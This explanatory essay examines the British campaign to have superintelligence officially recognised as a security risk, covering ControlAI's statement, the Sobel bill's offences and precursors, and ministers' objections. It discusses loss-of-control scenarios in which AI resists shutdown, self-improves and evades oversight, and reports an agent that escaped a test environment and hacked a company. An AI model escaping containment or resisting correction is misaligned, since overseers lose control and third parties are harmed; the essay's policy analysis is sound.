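# Should governments officially recognise superintelligence as a national and global security risk?

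## The ControlAI campaign and what official recognition means

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far surpasses the best human experts across almost all tasks. No company has announced such a system. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has spent two years asking parliamentarians to declare publicly that superintelligence would endanger national and global security. By mid-2026, more than 125 had done so. The group's supporters also want the government to recognise the danger officially. ControlAI sees official recognition as a step towards a law against building superintelligence.

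Frontier AI, by contrast, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a 2025 assessment of long-term threats, describes them as "highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks". People already use these models every day, so a rule about frontier AI would bind companies now, while a rule about superintelligence would concern something nobody is known to have built.

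Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety lab Apollo Research, has a scale of severity that starts with "deviation", which causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of what US agencies would count as a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though not impossible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Campaigners against superintelligence mostly mean the strict kind. A minister who uses the phrase may mean something much milder, and a system well short of superintelligence could plausibly cause the milder kinds.

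### ControlAI and its statement

ControlAI is a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs as chief executive. According to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, it had between 9 and 15 full-time staff during 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on British parliamentarians. Most of the detailed figures on the campaign come from that assessment and need some care, because it was written by members of Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded. The writers also let ControlAI comment on the draft, and they declare the conflict of interest themselves.

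There is little public information about who funds ControlAI. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the campaign's backers, but "backed" can mean endorsed as well as funded. ControlAI's page about its British work names no donors.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, the three short paragraphs that parliamentarians sign, begins with a reminder that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A signatory can accept that these people said this without holding any view on how likely extinction is, so lgonza goes a little too far in describing the signatories as recognising the extinction risk.

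The next claim is that specialised AIs, such as those for science and medicine, "boost growth, innovation, and public services", while superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Digital Watch reported this as a claim that *unregulated* superintelligence *could* threaten security, which is much easier to accept because it adds a condition and replaces "would" with "could". The two versions also support different policies. A ban looks like the natural response if superintelligence would compromise security however governments regulate it, but regulation might be enough if the danger comes from a lack of regulation.

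The signatories request the milder policy. They ask Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", a promise Labour made in its 2024 election manifesto. They do not ask for a ban, a treaty or, strictly speaking, official recognition. They state the risk in their own names and then ask for regulation. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords and leads the campaign there, explicitly calls for recognition. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, that success would include formal recognition of superintelligence as a national and global security threat, "with guardrails put in place", and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities.

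The text contrasts specialised AI with superintelligent AI but omits the general-purpose models that companies sell today, which are neither and which binding regulation would reach first. It also doesn't define superintelligence. In California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, Miotti calls for countries to prohibit superintelligence and describes it as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". If superintelligence is defined this way, it is a security risk by definition, and the open question is whether anyone will build it. Superintelligence is more usually defined by ability, and the security claim then needs an argument, because a system could conceivably outperform every human expert and still do as its operators wish.

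ControlAI has openly called for prohibition outside Britain. In its *Campaign Statement* for Canada, legislators call protection from superintelligence a national security priority and urge their government to negotiate an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". The British text is older. In Westminster, the group planned to make the problem widely known first and argue for a ban once it had a coalition.

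### How the campaign grew

Accounts of when the briefings began differ by up to three months. The earliest date is September 2024. ControlAI's page on its British work dates the start of systematic briefing to November 2024, and lgonza dates the cold outreach to politicians to December. All three dates could be right if a few early conversations came before an organised programme. The start date affects how fast the campaign appears to have moved. Over the sixteen months that lgonza counts, 125 signatures is nearly eight a month, but counting from September 2024 it is closer to six.

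ControlAI staff wrote to parliamentarians, briefed them in person or online on the risk of extinction from superintelligence, and asked them to sign the statement publicly. Early on, MPs and their aides told the group that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". Those who did sign could then make their own statements, speak in debates or table amendments.

More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by December 2025, and 125 by 5 May 2026. By then ControlAI had held over 160 meetings. lgonza reports that about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met the group went on to sign. Even if 160 meetings had each been with a different unconvinced politician, that rate would yield fewer than 80 signatures. So a substantial minority of the signatures must have come by other routes, such as email, or from politicians who had decided before their meeting.

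Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, whose members can't vote on Westminster bills. The campaign therefore had roughly 46 of the 650 MPs, or about 7%. lgonza ranks it among the fastest campaigns in recent British politics, which seems fair for a small group with an unfamiliar cause. But one of the comparison cases, the People's Pledge for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, though it had well-connected leaders and an issue that voters already knew.

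The breadth of support is more striking than the number:

- **Labour:** Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary; Anneliese Dodds, a former development minister; and John McDonnell, a former shadow chancellor.
- **Conservative:** Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI; Sir John Whittingdale, a former culture secretary; and Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a former environment minister.
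- **Other parties:** the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, Kirsty Blackman of the Scottish National Party, Liz Saville Roberts of Plaid Cymru, and four Green MPs.
- **Outside the main party benches:** Lord Butler of Brockwell, a former head of the civil service, and Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland.

Few of these people can now grant the official recognition the campaign wants, because that decision belongs to ministers. ControlAI has concentrated on backbenchers and peers, although it has also briefed the prime minister's office. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

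### The letter of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. They asked Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The signatories called superintelligence a "national and international security threat".

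News reports can easily confuse the two lists. The 125 people named support describing superintelligence as a security risk and regulating the most powerful systems, but this does not mean they support a ban, and some may oppose one. The smaller group that signed the letter supports a ban.

The difference between the two figures does not show that 50-odd signatories were unwilling to back prohibition. The letter came from MPs and peers, so it is better compared with the statement's 93 Westminster signatories. McDonnell, Goldsmith, Foster and Butler signed both, but the totals do not show how many others did. A missing name might mean that someone disagreed, or only that they did not answer an email in the second week of September. Neither list predicts a vote in the Commons, because both include peers, who do not vote there, and a government can instruct its own MPs to vote the other way.

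### What recognition could look like

Official recognition means that a government states in its own name that superintelligence is a security risk. It can do so in at least three ways, with very different consequences.

The easiest form of official recognition is a ministerial statement, and British ministers have made several that come close to it. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in a parliamentary answer, citing the head of MI5, that the "misuse or loss of control" of AI "poses serious risks" (Hanson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, called AI the greatest security challenge of the next decade, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). The prime minister, Burnham, went further on 30 November 2026, telling MPs that recursive self-improvement, in which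 AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human direction, was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point" (Self (2026), in *Burnham*).

None of the remarks that Self quotes contains the word "superintelligence". They could still count as recognition if the campaign's demand is read less literally, because much of what the campaigners fear is a system that improves itself beyond human control. Either way, such statements create no legal duty, and a later minister can drop them without repealing anything.

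A more durable option is an entry in one of the documents that the government uses for planning. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which came out on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers what officials call acute risks, meaning discrete events that demand an emergency response. For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and score it from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the number of standalone risks at 87. The seven new ones are:

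- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a failure of digital resilience
- interference in democracy
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas network

Loss of control of AI is not among them, although an MP asked in February whether it would be. Jarvis (2026), replying for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, made no commitment but said that the science and technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. So part of the government already plans for the possibility. The public register also leaves out some highly sensitive matters, so the classified assessment could contain more.

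The national register's framework does include AI, but in a lesser role. Officials treat it as something that makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch, and as a "chronic" risk, meaning a continuous, long-term challenge like climate change. A separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, covers chronic risks without scoring their likelihood. Its chapter on AI is explicitly about frontier models and warns that progress may outpace safety measures, but most of the chapter concerns biased outputs, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and jobs. The two longer-term uncertainties it lists are worker displacement and an arms race between countries.

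If superintelligence or loss of control were moved into the main register, the department responsible would have to describe a scenario and defend it before outside experts. It would also have to estimate the scenario's likelihood over five years for an accident or two for a malicious act, using bands that run from below 0.2% to above 25%. No such official British estimate is public, and almost any figure would be controversial. The Cabinet Office also lists in the register the capabilities needed to respond to each emergency and recover from it, so that the relevant bodies can plan. Those bodies include businesses that run essential services and England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health providers.

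All of this prepares for an emergency and places no restrictions on AI developers. It suits a limited loss of control much better than a permanent one, because a permanent loss would leave no recovery to plan for.

The National Security Strategy is broader and sets priorities instead of scoring risks. The Cabinet Office published the current one, *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025), in June 2025, and the government intends it to last for the whole parliament. *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments* (2025), a summary by the technology trade body techUK, lists plans to build national AI capacity, speed up adoption in key sectors and improve understanding of the security risks. The government also promised to keep the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models. None of the AI commitments that techUK lists deals specifically with superintelligence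 or loss of control. Including superintelligence in the strategy would not by itself give ministers new powers, but it would bring regular scrutiny, because a joint committee of both Houses examines the strategy and the government has to reply. The most recent reply is in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *First Special Report* (2026).

Only legislation can do that. Sobel's bill is the most ambitious proposal, but an earlier one shows how a law could recognise the risk without banning anything. In March 2026 Sobel and a cross-party group of MPs, advised by ControlAI, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. It would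 also require the minister to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment when lgonza wrote about it in May.

The shutdown power in that amendment depends on the expected harm, regardless of the kind of AI behind it, so nobody would have to decide whether a system was superintelligent before using the power. The amendment mentions superintelligence only in the duty to report. A ban on superintelligence would have to specify which systems count, because developers need to know in advance what the law forbids.

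## The case for recognition and a ban

Supporters of a ban say that superintelligence would endanger the country that built it, so every government has a selfish reason to prevent it. Alex Sobel made this case in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* before introducing the bill. The argument has five steps:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence.
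2. Nobody knows how to keep it under control.
3. An uncontrolled system would threaten the state that built it as much as that state's rivals.
4. Superintelligence would therefore be "a threat actor in its own right", and not a weapon that a country could own and use.
5. Every state therefore has a security interest in making sure that nobody builds it.

Few people dispute that companies are trying to build superintelligence, and there is good support for the claim that nobody yet knows how to control it. Sobel told the Commons on 8 September that "no company, government or individual" knows how, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. OpenAI has admitted something similar. In a Lords debate on 8 January, Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick quoted the company as saying that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control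 them, and that this "requires more technical work", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Geoffrey Irving, until recently the chief scientific officer of the AI Security Institute, thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet.

Sobel writes that if companies build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "nobody will control it once it exists", and that it will resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. This is the weakest part of the argument, because these predictions don't follow from the fact that nobody can control such a system today. Researchers might find a way before anyone builds one, or the system might turn out to do as its operators wish.

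LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, gives one reason to expect an AI to resist being switched off. If the AI pursued goals other than people's, they would want to switch it off. The AI would then have an incentive to stop them, which would give people even more reason to act first. But this argument assumes an AI whose goals differ from people's, and whether developers can avoid building one is disputed.

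If control is possible, superintelligence looks much more like a weapon. Lord Strasburger, who supports a moratorium, warned the Lords on 29 January that a small group might use it to concentrate economic and political power. US president Donald Trump sees the same prospect as a prize, and said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A government that expects to control superintelligence has a reason to build it first, and will not accept that its security depends on prevention.

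This gap matters much more for a ban than for official recognition. Governments already plan for emergencies they consider very unlikely, so a credible chance of losing control of superintelligence would be enough to call it a security risk. To justify a ban, supporters also have to show that the danger outweighs the benefits of a controllable system.

### What peers asked ministers to do

Peers have asked for both recognition and a ban. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the debate of 8 January with a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous AI systems that may "evade human oversight and control". Fairfax then asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement against it.

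Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, secured a debate on an international moratorium. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee used the debate to ask for formal acknowledgement that the risk of extinction from superintelligence is "a national security priority" (Hansard, 2026). She also wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit superintelligence.

Both requests go further than the campaign statement, which mentions extinction only as a warning from others. They may also be harder for a minister to grant. A system that shut down the power grid would be a national security emergency even if everyone survived, so a minister could accept the security risk while doubting that extinction is likely.

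Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, told the same debate that Britain might face "a catastrophe for humanity" and that a moratorium would be highly desirable, but she did not think one was possible in the short term. She suggested starting by requiring companies to report what they are doing.

### The precedents

Supporters often answer such doubts by pointing to earlier agreements. Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98% of countries have ratified. It is probably the closest precedent to what the campaign wants, because it bans a whole class of weapon, provides for inspections, and controls some of the ingredients.

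Governments had decades of experience with chemical weapons before they agreed to ban them in the 1990s. They knew what the weapons did, and many armed forces had come to see them as of limited use. Nobody has seen a superintelligent system, and some governments expect it to be extremely useful. The Chemical Weapons Convention has also survived violations, including Syria's use of sarin after joining, but a ban on superintelligence might fail after a single violation if one uncontrolled system is as dangerous as the ban's supporters believe.

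Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, preferred the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He wrongly told peers that every country signed it within two years. The protocol took effect in 1989 but was not universally ratified until 2009. It still helps the supporters in one respect, because governments agreed on it before scientists had firmly established that these chemicals caused the ozone hole over Antarctica.

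The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because manufacturers could develop substitutes, so nobody had to give up refrigerators. Supporters of a ban might argue that specialised AI is a similar substitute for superintelligence. That is plausible for medical research, but much less so for a government that wants superintelligence for military advantage.

Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, offered a British example on 8 January. In 1984 a committee under Mary Warnock proposed banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. Harding said that scientists at the time could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. The rule has lasted for 40 years, which is good evidence that a country can agree on a limit before the technology reaches it.

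Warnock's rule has two advantages that a ban on superintelligence would lack. Its 14-day limit is easy to measure, and it barely restricted scientists at first because no laboratory could reach the limit. The rule also allowed embryo research up to that point rather than banning it outright. Harding asked for an inquiry like Warnock's into what people want advanced AI to do. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, supported that idea on 29 January but called a moratorium unenforceable.

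### What the Sobel bill would do

ControlAI wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg and describes it in *UK ASI Draft Bill* as a first step towards an international agreement. It is a private member's bill, which rarely becomes law, and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers will not support it.

No official print of the bill appears to be public. The fullest text is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft written before the bill was introduced, so the version before the Commons may differ. Pinsent Masons quoted almost the same central definition when it reported the bill's introduction, but may have taken it from the draft. The draft also contains some mistakes. For example, the penalty for developers who ignore its precautions refers to a subsection about the minister's duties.

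Section 3 defines superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft does not make clear whether a system must be able to do this to all four or only one. Parliament would recognise the security risk by passing the bill, because the definition includes it.

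Under the bill's definition, unlike the usual one, a specialised hacking system could qualify without being better than people at anything else. Sobel's earlier amendment, as ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* shows, uses the same definition as Miotti and so covers only systems that can act "autonomously". Section 3 has no such condition, so the bill would also ban a perfectly obedient system that its owner could use to overthrow the government. The case for the bill therefore depends less on the threat-actor argument than Sobel's speech suggests.

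A definition like this creates a practical problem, because nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army. A lawyer makes the general point in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*: regulation has to take effect before the harm occurs. The draft deals with this by regulating three sorts of "precursor":

- Precursor resources are measurable inputs to building superintelligence. The home secretary would have to list computing power as one, and could make large suppliers keep a register of who uses it and how much.
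- Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close. The compulsory ones are hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The AI must be able to do these things "independently", meaning without meaningful human direction.
- Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The only compulsory one is automated AI research and development.

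The main offences carry the same maximum penalties, whether they concern superintelligence itself or an accelerant:

| Offence | What the prosecution must show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence or facilitating its development (s.7) | Intention or recklessness | Life imprisonment for individuals; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
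| Deploying or operating superintelligence (s.9) | Intention | The same |
| Working on a precursor accelerant (s.14) | Intention | The same |
| Ignoring the required precautions (s.13) | No reasonable excuse | A fine that ministers would set |
| Disobeying an emergency direction (s.29) | No reasonable excuse | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

The formula for company fines matches the one that Ofcom, the communications regulator, already uses for online safety. Other penalties are much harsher. After a conviction under section 7 or 9, the court would have to confiscate the relevant models, data, code and hardware, and normally order their destruction. The prohibition also applies to the state, so the Ministry of Defence could not build superintelligence either.

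Under section 29, the home secretary could order a developer to stop an activity or restrict a system when a precursor skill was approaching a level that threatened national security. The home secretary could do this even if the developer had broken no rules. Each order could last up to six months, and the home secretary could renew it after giving Parliament reasons.

Sections 32 to 34 would require the government to seek a worldwide ban, with inspections and measures to induce other countries to join, and to convene or co-host a ministerial meeting at least once in each half of the year. Within six months of the bill becoming law, the home secretary would need plans for how the armed forces, intelligence services and police would respond if someone built superintelligence in Britain or abroad. Officials would then rehearse the plans every six months. Even without a treaty, these duties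 would be a large practical change.

### An example: a model that learns to hack

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of £2 billion trains a model in London, and the model becomes much better at hacking without human direction.

If the developer set out to materially improve a precursor skill, it has probably committed the intentional offence, because Section 7 treats such work as facilitating superintelligence. The developer need not have wanted to build superintelligence. It would also be no defence that the model was meant to find security holes so that customers could fix them.

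If the developer only wanted a better programming assistant and the hacking ability was a side effect, the question is whether the developer was reckless. Because the training improved a precursor skill, the court would presume that it carried a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer failed to consider that risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

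Much would depend on whether the developer had taken the precautions that ministers had prescribed, such as filtering hacking material out of the training data. Skipping a relevant precaution would be enough to establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. A developer that had taken the precautions, tested the model as it trained and acted on the warnings would have a good chance of acquittal, but the home secretary could still order the developer to stop using the model.

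The deliberate and the reckless developer face the same maximum fine of £200 million, which is 10% of their £2 billion annual turnover and well above the £18 million alternative. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which is about £274,000 a day or £100 million over a full year.

The £18 million alternative matters only to companies with a turnover below £180 million. A start-up with billions in investment and no sales might therefore face a maximum fine that is small compared with its spending on computing. Prison would be the more serious threat to its executives. If the developer had done all this work abroad, it would have committed no offence, which is one reason the bill's supporters want a treaty.

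### Would a ban outlaw work already under way?

The most serious objection to the draft itself is that it would criminalise ordinary AI research. Section 14 bans work aimed at substantially automating AI research, and companies are already doing such work.

On 23 September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Democratic congressman Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act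 Release Summary* from Sanders' office calls the "corporate death penalty".

Del Schlangen argued in the American magazine Reason in November that, by its sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing now. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six precursor traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors' press release had said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

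That reading of the American bill seems right. The British draft is narrower, since it does not criminalise merely possessing a model that could automate research. Its ban on automated research also applies only where the AI helps decide the goals, designs or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A researcher could still ask an AI to write the code for an experiment the researcher had designed. But a team that built AI agents to choose and run their own experiments overnight would probably be breaking the law.

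That could still stop a great deal of work. Schlangen cites an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Section 14 would not cover all of that use, but requiring human approval at every stage would reduce the speedup. The draft has no exemption for safety research, so it would also restrict attempts to automate the search for ways to control AI, even though the bill's supporters say nobody knows how to control it.

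Supporters can reply that a useful ban has to stop some current work. If automated research is the most likely route to superintelligence, a law that waited for the finished system would come too late. Roll Call reported that Sanders called it irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced when their leaders admit they are losing control. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and that no other industry operates under voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. In Britain, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argued for outlawing the pursuit of superintelligence while keeping the benefits of AI for growth.

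Some people inside the companies agree. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking personally, as saying that a ban would be "a positive change for the foreseeable future".

This answers the complaint that the bills affect existing work well, but it does not settle where the line should be. The lawyer who criticised bans defined by outcome wanted clear thresholds, like the concrete precursors that nuclear treaties prohibit. "Material improvement" in hacking is not a clear threshold, because under the Sobel draft it depends on whether an expert would see a meaningful increase in ability, and two experts could easily disagree about the same model.

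Views differ on how long a ban should last. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. In the Lords, Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park took a position closer to Marcus's, asking for a prohibition "unless and until we know how it can be controlled". The Sobel draft contains no such condition, so building superintelligence in Britain would remain a crime until Parliament changed the law, even if researchers learned to control it.

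## The case against: growth, rival states and doubts about extinction

British ministers oppose banning superintelligence but do not deny that it could be dangerous. In a written answer in December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but said the possibility "must be taken seriously". The following month Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, told peers that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and "whether it is achievable" (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 3 February Lord Leong, answering for the government, said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. He added that this would "significantly impact the UK's economy and national security" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

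Leong's answer is already close to what the campaign wants. Uncertainty is a better reason to hesitate over a criminal law, which has to define what it forbids, than it is to refuse official recognition.

### Regulating AI where people use it

The government's main argument is that, because AI is a general-purpose technology, regulators who already understand fields such as health or finance should deal with its use there. A system that reads hospital scans has different dangers from one that approves loans. The information regulator has published guidance on AI and data protection, and the Financial Conduct Authority is reviewing how AI could change financial services. In December 2025 the technology department answered ControlAI's campaign by saying that "AI is already regulated in the UK", California Insider reported.

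This approach suits most AI, and Lloyd claimed only that it was right for "the vast majority". Superintelligence could be an exception. In the Lords debate of 29 January, recorded in Hansard, Lord Clement-Jones said that regulating use fails once a system surpasses people in every domain, because "we will have lost the ability to control it at all".

Clement-Jones assumes that superintelligence would escape control, which not everyone accepts. But developers can also lose control of much weaker systems before anyone uses them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental agents had broken out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. According to Ahmed, the agent was reportedly loose for a week before OpenAI noticed. Regulation that applies only once a system is in use would come too late to prevent incidents like this.

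Existing regulators also have little power to stop a release. In February Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which of them could block the deployment of a dangerous system. Narayan could think of only one example, a set of conditions on automated decisions in a 2025 data law, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Most regulators check after a release whether the company has obeyed the law. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked whether the government had finished looking for gaps in AI regulation. Narayan had not seen any single analysis that covered AI as a whole.

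In October, the minister made a stronger case in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan said that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors at first. Narayan concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as new laws, and gave the AI Security Institute as a modern example.

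It is a good argument against passing a law nobody can enforce. But an Act of Parliament created those four inspectors' jobs and gave them the power to enter mills. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists but no power to make a company hand over a model. Lord Tarassenko, who opposes a moratorium, suggested in January that ministers consult on giving it that power. Narayan told the human rights committee a month later that the institute already had unparalleled access and did not need reform.

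### Growth as a form of security

Ministers also say that Britain will be safer if it leads the world in developing and deploying AI. Lloyd told peers on 29 January that this "will keep us safest of all". *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reported this as the government's reason for dismissing a moratorium.

Narayan told the human rights committee that a country that depends on others for chips and models cannot bargain over how they are used, so Britain should first secure enough of them, then buy from several suppliers, and eventually build more of its own. The government has put more than £500 million into a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies. In a Lords exchange on 16 July, a minister promised a "regulation for growth Bill" to help Britain seize the opportunities of AI. Clement-Jones had complained in January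 that there was still no consultation or draft law to fulfil Labour's manifesto promise of binding regulation.

A country with its own AI industry would plausibly have more influence over an international agreement. But ministers can support such an industry and still recognise the danger, as Luciana Berger wants them to. A competitive industry would also do little to protect Britain from an uncontrolled system built in California. Pinsent Masons reported that Sobel told the Commons superintelligence would not be "a tool that we can leverage". If that is right, Britain would not gain leverage by building it.

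### Why ministers rejected the Sobel bill

The government said on 8 September that the Sobel bill was not the "right approach", although Figueiredo reported that it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. Two weeks later, Narayan (2026) wrote to a Commons committee, still keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 28 September Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the Foreign Office, repeated that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, with "targeted action where required".

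At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan also said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. The minister therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

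This is a weak argument. Breese quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, as saying that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, but is unlikely to have committed a crime. A developer that pays for licences or uses its own data can train whatever it likes. The lack of data centres may not last either, because the government has announced five "AI growth zones" to get more built.

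On 12 October the minister set out the narrower measures in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), promising to use frontier AI to strengthen the government's cyber defences and to set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. Ministers would also consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel had tried to amend in March, could better protect essential services. These measures would help Britain cope with an AI system that had gone wrong, but they would not stop anyone from building one.

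### Rival states

Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the Lords on 29 January that regulating superintelligence works only if every country takes part. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium and huge facilities that other countries can observe, yet North Korea still acquired them. Markham argued that superintelligence would be easier to build and hide, and that whoever built it first would probably "take all". He said a "one-sided moratorium" would restrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on.

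Markham probably underestimates how hard it would be to hide such a project today. Companies train the most capable models in enormous data centres, which few organisations can afford and which satellites can see. That may change as training becomes cheaper. Narayan also pointed out in October that developers now distribute increasingly capable models openly, which makes it impossible for Britain to isolate itself.

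The argument also assumes that the winner could control what it built. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who called the debate, had already said that no country, including the United States and China, had an interest in losing control of its military systems or critical infrastructure. But a government that expects to keep control may still decide to race to build superintelligence.

Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, so Markham's objection applies better to the Sobel bill, which would ban superintelligence in Britain before other countries had agreed to do the same. Even then, a British ban would not give North Korea the lead, because American companies already have it. Britain could still lose valuable work, because many of the people who work on Google's Gemini models are based at Google DeepMind in London, and Google could move that work abroad. If Narayan is right that nobody can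 build superintelligence in Britain anyway, Britain would lose even less from a ban.

A treaty would avoid the problem of acting alone, but somebody would have to enforce it. After talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, Tarassenko concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Patel, another crossbencher, agreed that moratoriums would not work and worried about losing medical advances. Baroness Neville-Jones thought the United States would probably obstruct an agreement while Donald Trump was president.

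Supporters have only a partial answer to this. Lord Strasburger admitted that a moratorium would be even harder to enforce than to agree, but said "there is no choice", which does not explain how to enforce one. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI makes the more practical suggestion of monitoring and restricting the technologies that lead to superintelligence. Inspectors could probably find a large data centre, but would have more trouble finding a small group that had discovered how to get much more from fewer chips.

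None of this is a good reason to refuse official recognition. A minister can call superintelligence a security risk without knowing how to enforce a treaty, just as governments recognise terrorism as a risk without being able to prevent every attack. Markham's own argument supports recognition, because a technology that could let al-Qaeda "take all" is a threat to national security. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, signed the campaign statement and still told peers in January that regulation would have to be global because companies can do the research almost anywhere.

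### What the companies want

Some company leaders partly agree with the campaigners. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January that he would support a pause in AI development if other companies and countries joined. Hunt urged the government to "take him at his word". By July Hassabis was calling for "robust safeguards" and a new regulatory regime led by the United States, according to Ahmed.

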